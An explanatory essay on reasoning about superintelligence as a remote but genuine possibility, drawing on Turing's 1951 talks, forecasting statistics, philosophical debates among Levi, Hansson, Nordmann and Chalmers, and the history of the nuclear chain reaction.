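# Superintelligent machines as a remote but genuine possibility: how to weigh distant and uncertain timelines

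## What does it mean to call superintelligence a remote but genuine possibility?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. The idea is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that bans machines for fear that they will replace humans. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build a superintelligence, or whether anyone will, which makes it hard to decide how much attention to give something that may be a year away, may be a century away, or may never come.

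Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, raised a version of this problem in a radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May 1951. It was the third of five talks broadcast that spring on the Third Programme, the BBC's service for serious music, literature and speech. A typical Third Programme broadcast reached perhaps 90,000 people, according to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004). Jones also found that speakers in the series repeatedly reassured listeners that the work would not lead to "electronic brains". Turing was the exception, and thought it "not altogether unreasonable" to call digital computers brains.

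Near the end he considered why people disliked the idea of a thinking machine. Such a machine might think better than its makers, and even if they controlled it by cutting the power at the right moments, he thought, humanity would "feel greatly humbled". He pointed out that the pig or the rat might overtake us too. Hardly anyone would dispute that this could happen in theory, but people have lived beside pigs and rats for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer that they assume it is millions of years off and don't worry about it. He called the danger from machines "much closer". If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and something that can give us anxiety.

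The comparison between computers and pigs depends on how fast each can improve. Earlier in the talk, Turing had said that a brain-like computer still needed a programme that nobody yet knew how to write and probably at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester computer. He did not relate these requirements to the pigs, but they bear on the comparison because people could work on both obstacles, whereas a pig's brain improves at roughly the pace of evolution.

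### One talk or two?

Turing's best-known remarks about machines taking over come from a different lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". In it he assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were "a genuine possibility" and asked what would follow. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He gave the lecture on The '51 Society, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service made in Manchester, according to an editorial introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*. King's College, Cambridge, which holds the typescript (*AMT/B/4* in the Turing Digital Archive), dates it only to about 1951.

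Later writers merge the two lectures. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), for example, strings together a sentence from the Heretical Theory, one from the May talk, and another from the Heretical Theory, all in a paragraph about Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. But Turing made different claims in the two lectures. In May he gave an outer date and spoke of humiliation, while in the Heretical Theory he predicted a loss of control and said only that it would happen "at some stage". A reader of the merged version would think he had forecast a machine takeover within a stated period, a forecast that appears in neither passage.

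### Four questions in one word

"Remote" can mean unlikely or far in the future. In discussions of superintelligence, people often also use the word to cover whether superintelligence is possible at all and how much would be at stake if it happened. Turing gave a separate answer to each of these questions in his May talk.

Turing based his argument that it could happen on what he called the universality of digital computers. A digital computer can imitate any machine that takes in data and prints out results. If the brain is a machine of that kind, then a computer with enough storage and speed and the right programme will behave like a brain. Turing acknowledged that one could challenge his assumptions, including the assumption that calculation could in principle predict what a brain does. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy rules this out. Jones quotes a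 different objection from Martin Armstrong, who reviewed the talk for the BBC's weekly *The Listener* and complained that to say a machine thinks is to misuse the word. That objection doesn't seem to reduce the danger, because a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would have the same effects on them whatever they called it.

Turing gave no probability for superintelligent machines, though he was "inclined to believe" that someone would find the programme. His timescale of a millennium applied only if such machines came at all, so a person could accept it and still think they will probably never come. The May talk mentions danger and humiliation as the stakes, and the Heretical Theory goes much further.

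Turing's example of pigs shows why it helps to separate whether something is possible from when it might happen. He granted that pigs might overtake us, but dismissed the concern solely because it was so distant. Agreeing that superintelligence is possible therefore settles very little about how seriously to take it.

People most easily confuse probability with date, and the two call for different responses. Imagine two towns in one valley, each with a thousand people at risk. Geologists tell the upper town that there is a 2% chance that the slope above it hides a fault. If the fault is there, the slope will give way within five years. If not, it will never give way. Engineers tell the lower town that its dam is sound today but its concrete is ageing, and that there is a 90% chance it will collapse in about a hundred years unless someone rebuilds it. Both mayors could truthfully call the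 danger remote, the upper town's because it is unlikely and the lower town's because it is far off.

The upper town's disaster will probably never happen, but the town must take any precautions now. It should pay for a survey to find out whether the fault exists, install an alarm and practise an evacuation. If the slope is still standing after five years, everyone can relax. An evacuation drill would be useless to the lower town, because nobody who took part would still be alive when it was needed. That town should stop people building below the dam, start a fund and make sure the engineers' report is not lost. It can wait some decades for better concrete.

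The two cases also illustrate *expected value*, which is each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The upper town's expected loss is 2% of a thousand lives, or 20, and the lower town's is 900. By this measure the dam is a much larger problem, even though the slope is more urgent.

Someone who calls superintelligence remote may mean that it is unlikely ever to be built ("it will probably never work") or that it is far in the future ("not in my lifetime"). Neither claim is a reason to do nothing.

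### What is supposed to arrive

Turing's dates depended on what he was predicting. In his May 1951 talk, he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typewritten questions so well that it would be extremely difficult to tell it from a man. In a BBC broadcast in January 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports this in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, where she calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000. That is a little strong, given the earlier talk. Perhaps he had an easier test in mind in 1951, or changed his mind over the next eight months. For machines overtaking humans altogether, a third threshold, he gave no date more specific than within the next millennium.

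Forecasters today use three main terms for what they are dating, and the terms are not interchangeable.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a machine about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. An example would be a system that an employer could put into almost any desk job and expect to do about as well as a competent person. Definitions vary widely. Some forecasters ask when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and others ask when it will learn on the job as readily as a person does. Each forecast therefore needs its own definition.

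*Superintelligence* sets a much higher standard. A program that far surpassed the best mathematicians, lawyers and drug designers would qualify, but one that could only beat every chess champion would not. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described much the same thing as an "ultraintelligent machine", which could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", as quoted in Prospect.

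*Transformative AI* is AI powerful enough to change civilisation. The definition depends on AI's effect on the world rather than on how it compares with human ability, so AI that doubled the rate of scientific progress would count even if it was very bad at half the things people do.

None of these terms has a sharp boundary. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers cannot say exactly which step took them into the cloud, but they were still right to prepare for it. He adds that the terms become less useful as one gets closer. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already counted as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but accepts that this is now debatable.

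### Peak, median and mean

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. It is properly a spread of probability over many possible dates, though people usually give a single year. Here is an invented example for a forecaster who thinks AGI could arrive at any of seven dates.

| Years from now | Chance of arrival then | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
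| 4 | 25% | 35% |
| 12 | 15% | 50% |
| 20 | 15% | 65% |
| 40 | 15% | 80% |
| 80 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 10% | 100% |

The *peak* is the single most likely date, which here is year 4. But the forecaster gives AGI only a 35% chance of arriving by then, and so thinks it probably won't.

The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. In the table, it is 12 years away, where the right-hand column reaches 50%.

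The *mean* is the average of the dates, each weighted by its chance, so here it is 0.2 + 1 + 1.8 + 3 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30 years. It is far later than the median because AGI can arrive only a little earlier than expected but may arrive very much later, and the late dates raise the average. Changing the last row from 100 years to Turing's thousand raises the mean to 120 years but leaves the peak and the median unchanged. If the last row is "never", the mean is undefined, since no number of years can stand for never. The forecaster can still average over the cases in which AGI does arrive (about 22 years), but that average leaves out the chance that it never does. This is a good reason to quote medians rather than means for a technology that may not come at all.

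An *80% interval* is a range of dates with a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. This forecaster's interval runs from 4 years to 80, and even a range that wide has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

Two people can share this exact forecast and still appear to disagree. One might tell a journalist that AGI will most likely come in four years, while the other says it probably won't come this decade. Both would be reading the table correctly. Ord thinks that a substantial amount of the public disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution.

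### How far off "remote" has been

Turing's thousand years was an outer limit, and we can't infer his median estimate from it, so comparing it with today's forecasts of a few years exaggerates the change. Still, a "long" timeline is now much shorter than it used to be. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people who worried about advanced AI considered 10 to 20 years a short timeline, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner recalled in an essay that Ord cites. A long timeline meant that there was no sign of AGI arriving in the next 30 years, and perhaps not this century. Many of those who now defend long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

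Informed forecasts in 2026 range from about a year to more than a century, and individual forecasters' own estimates span much of that range. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI early, gives a 10% chance that some system will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within about a year, and a 10% chance that this will take more than 25 years. Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI is 3 to 100 years.

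## What separates a genuine possibility from a merely conceivable one?

People can easily invent disasters that involve no contradiction, such as a new brand of paint that makes everyone sterile in fifty years or a radio broadcast that attracts hostile aliens. No government has enough people to study them all. But a bomb that could flatten a city once sounded just as far-fetched, and it did deserve study. People therefore need a way to sort the possibilities that merit study from those that don't, and how vividly they can picture an outcome is no guide.

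### Levi's serious possibilities

In works including *Serious possibility* (1979), the American philosopher Isaac Levi called the outcomes worth considering *serious possibilities*. For Levi, in *Degrees of Belief*, a conjecture is seriously possible if it is consistent with everything the inquirer fully believes at the time, meaning everything they treat as settled and see no point in checking.

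Suppose a detective has no doubt that the butler spent the night of the murder in prison. It is logically possible that he dug a tunnel and did it, but she won't investigate that. She thinks the gardener is very unlikely to be guilty, but nothing she believes rules him out, so he remains a suspect. A serious possibility can therefore be improbable, as long as it doesn't conflict with anything already settled.

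Olsson's *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* traces the idea to the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Descartes had recommended doubting whatever one could coherently doubt. Peirce replied that the mere logical possibility of error is no reason to doubt anything, and that real doubt needs a positive reason, usually a surprising experience. Levi held that a person can be certain of something today and still accept that new evidence may change their mind. The detective, for example, would reopen the butler's case if a prison guard found a tunnel.

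Peirce also warned against declaring that people will never find something out. His example was the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who held that nobody would ever know the chemical composition of the stars. Almost immediately afterward, scientists began to work it out with the spectroscope, which identifies elements by their light. Comte seems to have treated the lack of any known method as proof that no method could exist.

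One of Levi's own examples shows a weakness in his test. Before the invasion of Iraq, President Bush and his advisers presumably had no doubt that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction. By Levi's standard, the absence of such weapons was not a serious possibility for them, so they saw no point in further inspections. They were wrong about the weapons, and Olsson points out that even if they had no need to justify the belief to themselves, they arguably owed the public and the United Nations a justification. For a decision that affects other people, then, a serious possibility is better understood as one that nobody is entitled to rule out on the evidence.

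### Arguments from what could happen

Even if an outcome survives this test, it is still unclear what anyone should do about it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson took up this problem for nanotechnology, which is engineering at roughly the scale of molecules. His *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) defines a *mere possibility argument* as one that draws a conclusion about what to do solely from what an action could lead to. In the negative version, A can lead to B and B would be bad, so nobody should do A. In the positive version, B would be good, so somebody should do A.

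Such arguments are sometimes sound. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously listen. The warning seems to work because the visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down, and firing it could do no good comparable to the possible harm.

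But people can construct these arguments without limit. Almost any action, or failure to act, could start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson therefore proposes two checks.

In Hansson's *test of alternative effects*, one searches for an opposite outcome that is at least as plausible and important as the original. For example, someone might oppose research on insect-sized flying robots because armies could use them to attack. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, and if reliable intelligence makes war less likely, the same research could prevent a war. Hansson notes that when the two outcomes matter equally, the counterargument only cancels the original argument and does not prove the reverse.

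The *test of alternative causes* is a search for other ways to reach the same outcome. Enthusiasts said that nanotechnology could provide cheap desalination, but as far as anyone knew, biotechnology could too. Without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do it, the prospect was a reason to fund science in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

### From "if" to "then"

Hansson's checks apply once someone has granted that the technology could do what people hope or fear. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks writers on technology often grant this far too quickly. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) describes a habit of moving from a speculative "if" to a "then" that needs attention now. For example, someone might argue that if machines could read thoughts directly from the brain, then mental privacy would need legal protection. Lawyers might soon be debating that protection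 without anyone checking whether machines could read thoughts.

His sharpest example concerns ageing. It is fair to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts the research will succeed becomes an accomplice to murder, however remote success is.

Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. In that case, he says, the public and politicians first became convinced that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and only then looked for remedies. He also distinguishes physical possibility (what the laws of nature allow) from technical possibility (what humans can build). Many things are physically possible but not technically possible.

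Nordmann applied the criticism to AI. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, had argued that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Any picture of 2050 without human-level AI therefore rested on a big assumption, and people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. That is a little unfair, since an assumption can be risky even if it is probably true. But the passage Nordmann quotes gives no reason to think that such machines are feasible. Its argument would read just as well with "contact with aliens" in place of "human-level artificial intelligence".

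The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation was a red herring. A rule against discussing unlikely scenarios would exclude some of the most important work in ethics and leave scientists without guidance. In her view people should direct their efforts to whatever is most valuable, and ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can favour preparing for an improbable outcome if it would be bad enough. (How far this holds for very small probabilities is a separate and much harder question.)

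Nordmann and Rip (2009) answered in *Mind the gap revisited* that such arguments leave out opportunity costs. While ethicists were discussing mind-reading implants, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter patients' moods and even personalities. Hansson later argued similarly in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that unrealistic scenarios are hard to justify in applied ethics and do harm if they draw attention away from urgent problems.

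The two sides are closer than they sound. Opportunity cost is a cost, so Roache's reasoning can already include it. Nordmann and Rip accepted speculation but wanted "reality checks" on which predictions were plausible enough to merit reflection. In the case of superintelligence, they were asking for a positive argument that others could inspect and attack.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

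The Australian philosopher David Chalmers supplied one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, a stricter standard than most people apply. He then argues:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
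2. Once there is AI, there will soon be AI+, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers calls premise 1 "equivalence". He supports it mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that their arguments still allow the brain to be some other kind of mechanical system, and engineers could then build a machine that works the same way. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect imitation of a person might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, since the imitation would affect the world in the same way with or without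 a mind. The objection he takes most seriously is that some of what the brain does is not mechanical.

Chalmers also argued that since evolution produced intelligence once, it might be produced again artificially. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that our own existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because even if it evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, anyone who wonders about it will necessarily live on one of them. *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers's response to 26 commentaries, gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

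Premise 2 is **extension**. If people produce human-level AI by a method they can improve, such as through better programming or more computing power, they should be able to use it to build more intelligent AI. The method only has to improve enough to get from the intelligence of an average person to that of the cleverest one.

**Amplification** is premise 3, and rests on I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design one better than itself. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor scores 110, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before. The scores go 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, never reaching 120. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out because they require each generation to gain at least some fixed amount. With a minimum gain of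 one point, a hundred generations add at least a hundred points. McDermott can still ask why there should always be another generation that meets the minimum, and the answer depends on whether machines get better at design faster than the design problems get harder.

Defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers doesn't count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because his conclusion that superintelligence will arrive if there are no defeaters would then be trivial.

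His claims about timing are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He allowed about a century to simulate the brain's cells and connections well, another for the remaining details and a third for the body and its surroundings, and admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

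The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013), one of the commentators, took the argument to mean that superintelligence would not arrive in the lifetime of anyone then alive, unless people learned to live much longer. He was treating an outer limit as an estimate, as people have done with Turing's millennium. A child born in 2010 could easily be alive in 2100, and Chalmers thought the later steps might take only years.

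### Where the sceptics disagree

A sceptic who accepts this way of setting out the argument has to say which premise is false. Chalmers counted seven commentators as wholehearted sceptics, but only three of them engaged with the premises in detail.

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information, accepts that such AI is logically possible but considers it utterly implausible. Accepting logical possibility concedes little, because the butler's tunnel is logically possible too. Floridi's main claim is about what people can actually build. If "implausible" means only "unlikely", superintelligence remains a serious possibility, as the gardener did. Ruling it out would require a reason to think that the brain does something no artefact could do, or that ability stops rising near the human level.

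The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a more practical complaint in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, his response to an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky about Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newport objects that Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, went straight to the consequences of superintelligent machines without explaining how anyone would make one. He compares this to a bioethics lecture on how to fence in a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*, where the audience would want to know why the speaker expected cloned dinosaurs at all.

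Newport's account of how this happened is close to Nordmann's. He says people asked for years what would follow *if* a dangerous AI existed, and after ChatGPT appeared they began to ask what would follow *when* one existed. He dismisses the idea of machines designing ever better machines as a sleight of hand, because nobody knows how to make current systems powerful enough to begin. So he seems to doubt mainly that the process in premise 3 could start.

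Newport is right to ask for a case, although Chalmers had published one long before. But Newport also says he will start worrying about dinosaur paddocks once someone convinces him that cloning is close, which makes his objection partly about the date. In a comment on the essay, a safety researcher who shares his doubts about language models asked whether he thought superintelligence was impossible, more than twenty years away, or neither. The researcher also offered what seems to be a better version of the analogy, in which tens of thousands of experts are spending billions on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, and the sceptics among them expect it in fifteen years instead of five. In that case, the researcher argued, a lecture on fences would be sensible.

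Newport closes by saying that there are real problems to deal with in the meantime. Chalmers had already answered a similar complaint from two of his commentators. He wrote that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, leaving thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. That also seems a fair reply to Nordmann and Rip, who argue for limiting the attention a speculative danger gets but don't show that it should get none.

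### Pigs, starships and machines

Turing's superintelligent pigs make a useful comparison, and so does a spaceship that travels faster than light.

| | Superintelligent pigs | Faster-than-light travel | Superintelligent machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with settled science? | No | Yes, with relativity | None known |
| Anything comparable that already exists? | Human brains, which evolved from simpler ones | Nothing | Human brains, and machines that surpass people at particular tasks |
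| Known process that could lead there? | Evolution, over millions of years | None | Well-funded research, over an unknown period |
| Serious possibility this century? | No | No | Yes |

A faster-than-light spaceship conflicts with a result of relativity that physicists have good reason to treat as settled: no amount of energy can accelerate an object with mass to the speed of light. A repeatable experiment in which a signal outran light, unlike the wish to visit other stars, would be a reason to reopen the question.

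No law of nature prevents pigs from becoming superintelligent. The evidence only rules out their doing so by 2100, and it would no longer rule that out if rich companies began editing pigs' genes for intelligence and each litter solved harder puzzles than the last. So the same outcome can be a serious possibility over the next ten million years but not over the next hundred.

Hansson's tests rule out bad arguments in each case. Suppose someone wants to close pig farms before pigs evolve to overtake us. Wild boar would go on evolving anyway, so the argument fails the test of alternative causes. Someone else wants to ban rocket research because a faster-than-light ship might bring back a plague from another star. The ship might equally bring back a cure, so that argument fails the test of alternative effects.

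Some people argue for stopping AI research because it could produce a disastrous superintelligence. Stopping would probably prevent that, since nobody is likely to build a superintelligence without the research. But it could also prevent the benefits, and Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits and the end of the human race among the dangers. The mere possibility of either outcome can't settle whether to build the machine, so people on both sides need reasons to think that their outcome is more likely or matters more. Both possibilities are reasons to *study* it, however, and a technology that might cure every disease or kill everyone deserves more attention than one that could do only one of these.

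### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 have changed

The equivalence premise has become much harder to doubt. When Chalmers wrote in 2010, he thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists tasks that researchers once cited as evidence that superintelligence was far off, including basic image recognition, translation, computer programming and the board game Go. AI can now do them all. MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence, but anyone can check its list. The AI systems that do these tasks learned from data and practice without copying a brain, so rejecting Chalmers's argument from brain simulation is no longer enough to reject his premise.

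Later events have weakened Newport's strongest evidence. He wrote that the best coding models seemed to struggle to produce programs much beyond basic demonstrations. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were writing software that companies use and doing parts of AI research under human direction. This weakens his claim that nobody knows how AI systems might begin to design their own successors, though it does not show that they could do so unaided.

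The evidence for the extension premise is mixed. Machines have surpassed human ability in games such as Go and in some kinds of mathematics, but the same systems still fail at tasks that a competent office worker manages easily. Chalmers assumed for simplicity that one measure of intelligence could rank any two systems, and this now looks doubtful. A machine may be far better than the best human at one kind of work before it is average at another, in which case AI, AI+ and AI++ might not arrive in that order, or on identifiable dates.

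The amplification premise is still the easiest to doubt. AI that helps engineers build better AI is the beginning of the loop Good described, but McDermott's series of shrinking gains also begins with a real gain. Faster research is not enough to tell the two apart, and Chalmers himself doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. MIRI expects runaway growth once AI can automate enough of the research, and thinks AI could vastly exceed human ability before returns fall sharply, but nobody has observed that stage. MIRI also grants that nothing known rules out either superintelligence within a year or a long stall in which researchers have to look for new methods.

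Defeaters have also become less hypothetical. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want governments to ban the development of more powerful systems. If they succeeded, superintelligence might never exist even if all three of Chalmers's premises were true.

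## How well have experts judged far-off technologies?

People who accept that a technology is a serious possibility usually want an expert to predict when it will arrive. Those who expect superintelligence soon often cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power nine years before the first reactor ran. Those who expect it late point out that physicists have been promising fusion power since the 1950s. Both examples are accurate, but we can learn less from them than people think.

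### What Rutherford dismissed

Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke at the British Association's annual meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that he said anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine.

Rutherford had a particular method in mind. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his laboratory, had fired protons at lithium and split some of its nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more energy than the proton carried. But almost all the protons missed, and Rutherford later estimated that only one in a hundred million hit. Even if each proton carried only 20,000 electronvolts, the experimenters would have spent over 100,000 times as much energy as they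 got back, and no power station has ever used this method.

Newspapers dropped Rutherford's qualification. *The Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), kept the point about inefficient protons but left out "present knowledge". In his native New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported two days after the talk that experiments had proved the hope of releasing atomic energy to be moonshine, though Rutherford had been speaking of only one method.

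Rutherford himself remained interested in another method, which used neutrons. The neutron, discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report of the meeting in *Nature*, called atomic power the "merest moonshine" but described the neutron as certain to be a powerful research tool. In a lecture in January 1936, Rutherford said that slow neutrons would open up new possibilities if someone could produce them in large numbers using little energy.

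The historian John Jenkin has argued, according to Backreaction, that Rutherford foresaw atomic weapons and deliberately played down the prospect. This has some support, since around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether this was more than idle chatter. Rutherford also recommended slow neutrons in a public lecture, which he would hardly have done if he were trying to hide the route to a bomb.

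Other scientists had been arguing about atomic energy for decades. Badash and colleagues collected their opinions, including these:

| Year | Scientist | Opinion on harnessing atomic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | Inevitable, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | It will come, but after travel to the moon |
| 1933 | Ernest Lawrence, physicist | Uncertain, but a matter of better marksmanship |
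| 1934 | Lev Landau, physicist | Achievable if neutrons set off a reaction that releases more neutrons |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie, physicist | Scientists will learn to cause explosive chain reactions |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr, physicist | More remote the more physicists learn |

Anyone who polled these people would have learned very little about the date. Deferring to the most distinguished would not have helped either, since Bohr was among the greatest physicists alive and, less than seven years before the first reactor, he thought the goal was receding. Landau's answer was the most useful because, although he gave no date, he named the observation that would settle the matter.

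### Szilard and the chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Nazi Germany, read about Rutherford's talk in London and wanted to prove him wrong. He imagined an element whose nucleus would absorb one neutron and release two. Those two would split two more nuclei and release four neutrons, then eight, and after eighty rounds there would be more than a million billion billion. The reaction would supply its own neutrons, so nobody would need to aim a beam of particles at the nuclei.

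In the popular version, Szilard had the idea at a traffic light on 12 September 1933, the day he read the report. The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, points out that he told the story in two ways. In one he had the idea at once, and in the other he thought about the problem for weeks before it came to him in early October. She prefers the October version but admits she is guessing.

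Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and had it kept secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein shows on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the patent was muddled. Szilard had no evidence that any element would behave as he needed. His main example passed particles back and forth between carbon and beryllium, and relied on pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. That chain would not have multiplied. He also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but that reaction consumes energy. A draft from March 1934 mentioned uranium and thorium, but Szilard later removed that passage.

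Jardine says Szilard's patent described using chain reactions to create explosions. Wellerstein finds that it describes neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and he thinks a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the whole scheme. A commenter on his post objected that this gives Szilard too little credit, since Rutherford had proposed paired neutrons in 1920. That makes Szilard's assumption of paired neutrons respectable for its time, but he still had no fuel for the reaction.

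By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up too. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element about half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The uranium nucleus had split in two. When Szilard heard the news in January, he cancelled his letter by telegram.

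The discovery of fission was "totally unexpected", according to *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015). Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been bombarding uranium since 1934 and had almost certainly been splitting it, but they and others mistook the products for new elements heavier than uranium. So for over four years, the leading specialists produced the decisive reaction in their own laboratories without recognising it.

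### Fermi's ten per cent

Fission could provide power only through a chain reaction, which required each split to release enough new neutrons to keep the process going. About twenty years later, Szilard described what happened next in his recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*.

Around the end of January 1939, Leo Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University in New York, to tell his new colleague Enrico Fermi that the possibility of a chain reaction should be kept secret because it might lead to bombs. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that someone could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that if he had pneumonia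 and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited.

Rabi had agreed with Rutherford in 1933. Here he objected to Fermi's word "remote" but didn't dispute his number. Fermi had used the word as though a low probability were enough to decide what to do.

Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but meant opposite things by it. Fermi meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction until there was evidence, while Szilard meant assuming that it would work and taking every precaution. Fermi's rule helps a scientist avoid believing something false, but it can leave people unprepared for something true, which is the danger Szilard's rule addresses. Two people could agree that the chance was exactly ten per cent and still follow different rules, much as an engineer may doubt that a flood will come this year and still build the bridge to withstand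 one.

They argued about secrecy as a precaution. Fermi opposed it but agreed to go along with the majority. After Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its own evidence of neutrons, Columbia decided to publish too. Fermi did investigate the possibility he had called remote. Herbert Anderson, the student who carried out the experiments with him, writes in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* that Fermi had raised the release of neutrons at a meeting in Washington on 26 January and had a list of experiments ready by the 29th.

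Szilard soon borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and set up an experiment at Columbia with Walter Zinn. On 3 March 1939 they saw about two neutrons emitted for each one absorbed. Fermi's experiment also found the emitted neutrons.

### Was ten per cent a fair estimate?

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that Fermi's doubts about a nuclear chain reaction were not justified. It questions what physical argument he had and suggests that the idea probably just felt crazy to him. Some of Fermi's defenders point out that uranium in the ground had never exploded. The essay responds that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature doesn't, and that people can always find plausible arguments against things that turn out to be true.

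The essay leaves out fission and implies that Szilard took his 1933 idea to Rabi and Fermi. This makes Fermi's scepticism hard to judge, because a ten per cent chance would have been generous for the beryllium scheme of 1934, but by January 1939 fission was a much better candidate.

Physicists also had a positive reason to expect neutrons. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons for each proton than medium-sized ones, so the two halves of a uranium nucleus start out with too many. Szilard thought they must throw some off, and Fermi had made the same argument in Washington. But a nucleus can also get rid of an excess by turning neutrons into protons, which would not help a chain reaction. As Anderson put it, nothing then known guaranteed that fission released neutrons, so someone had to look for them.

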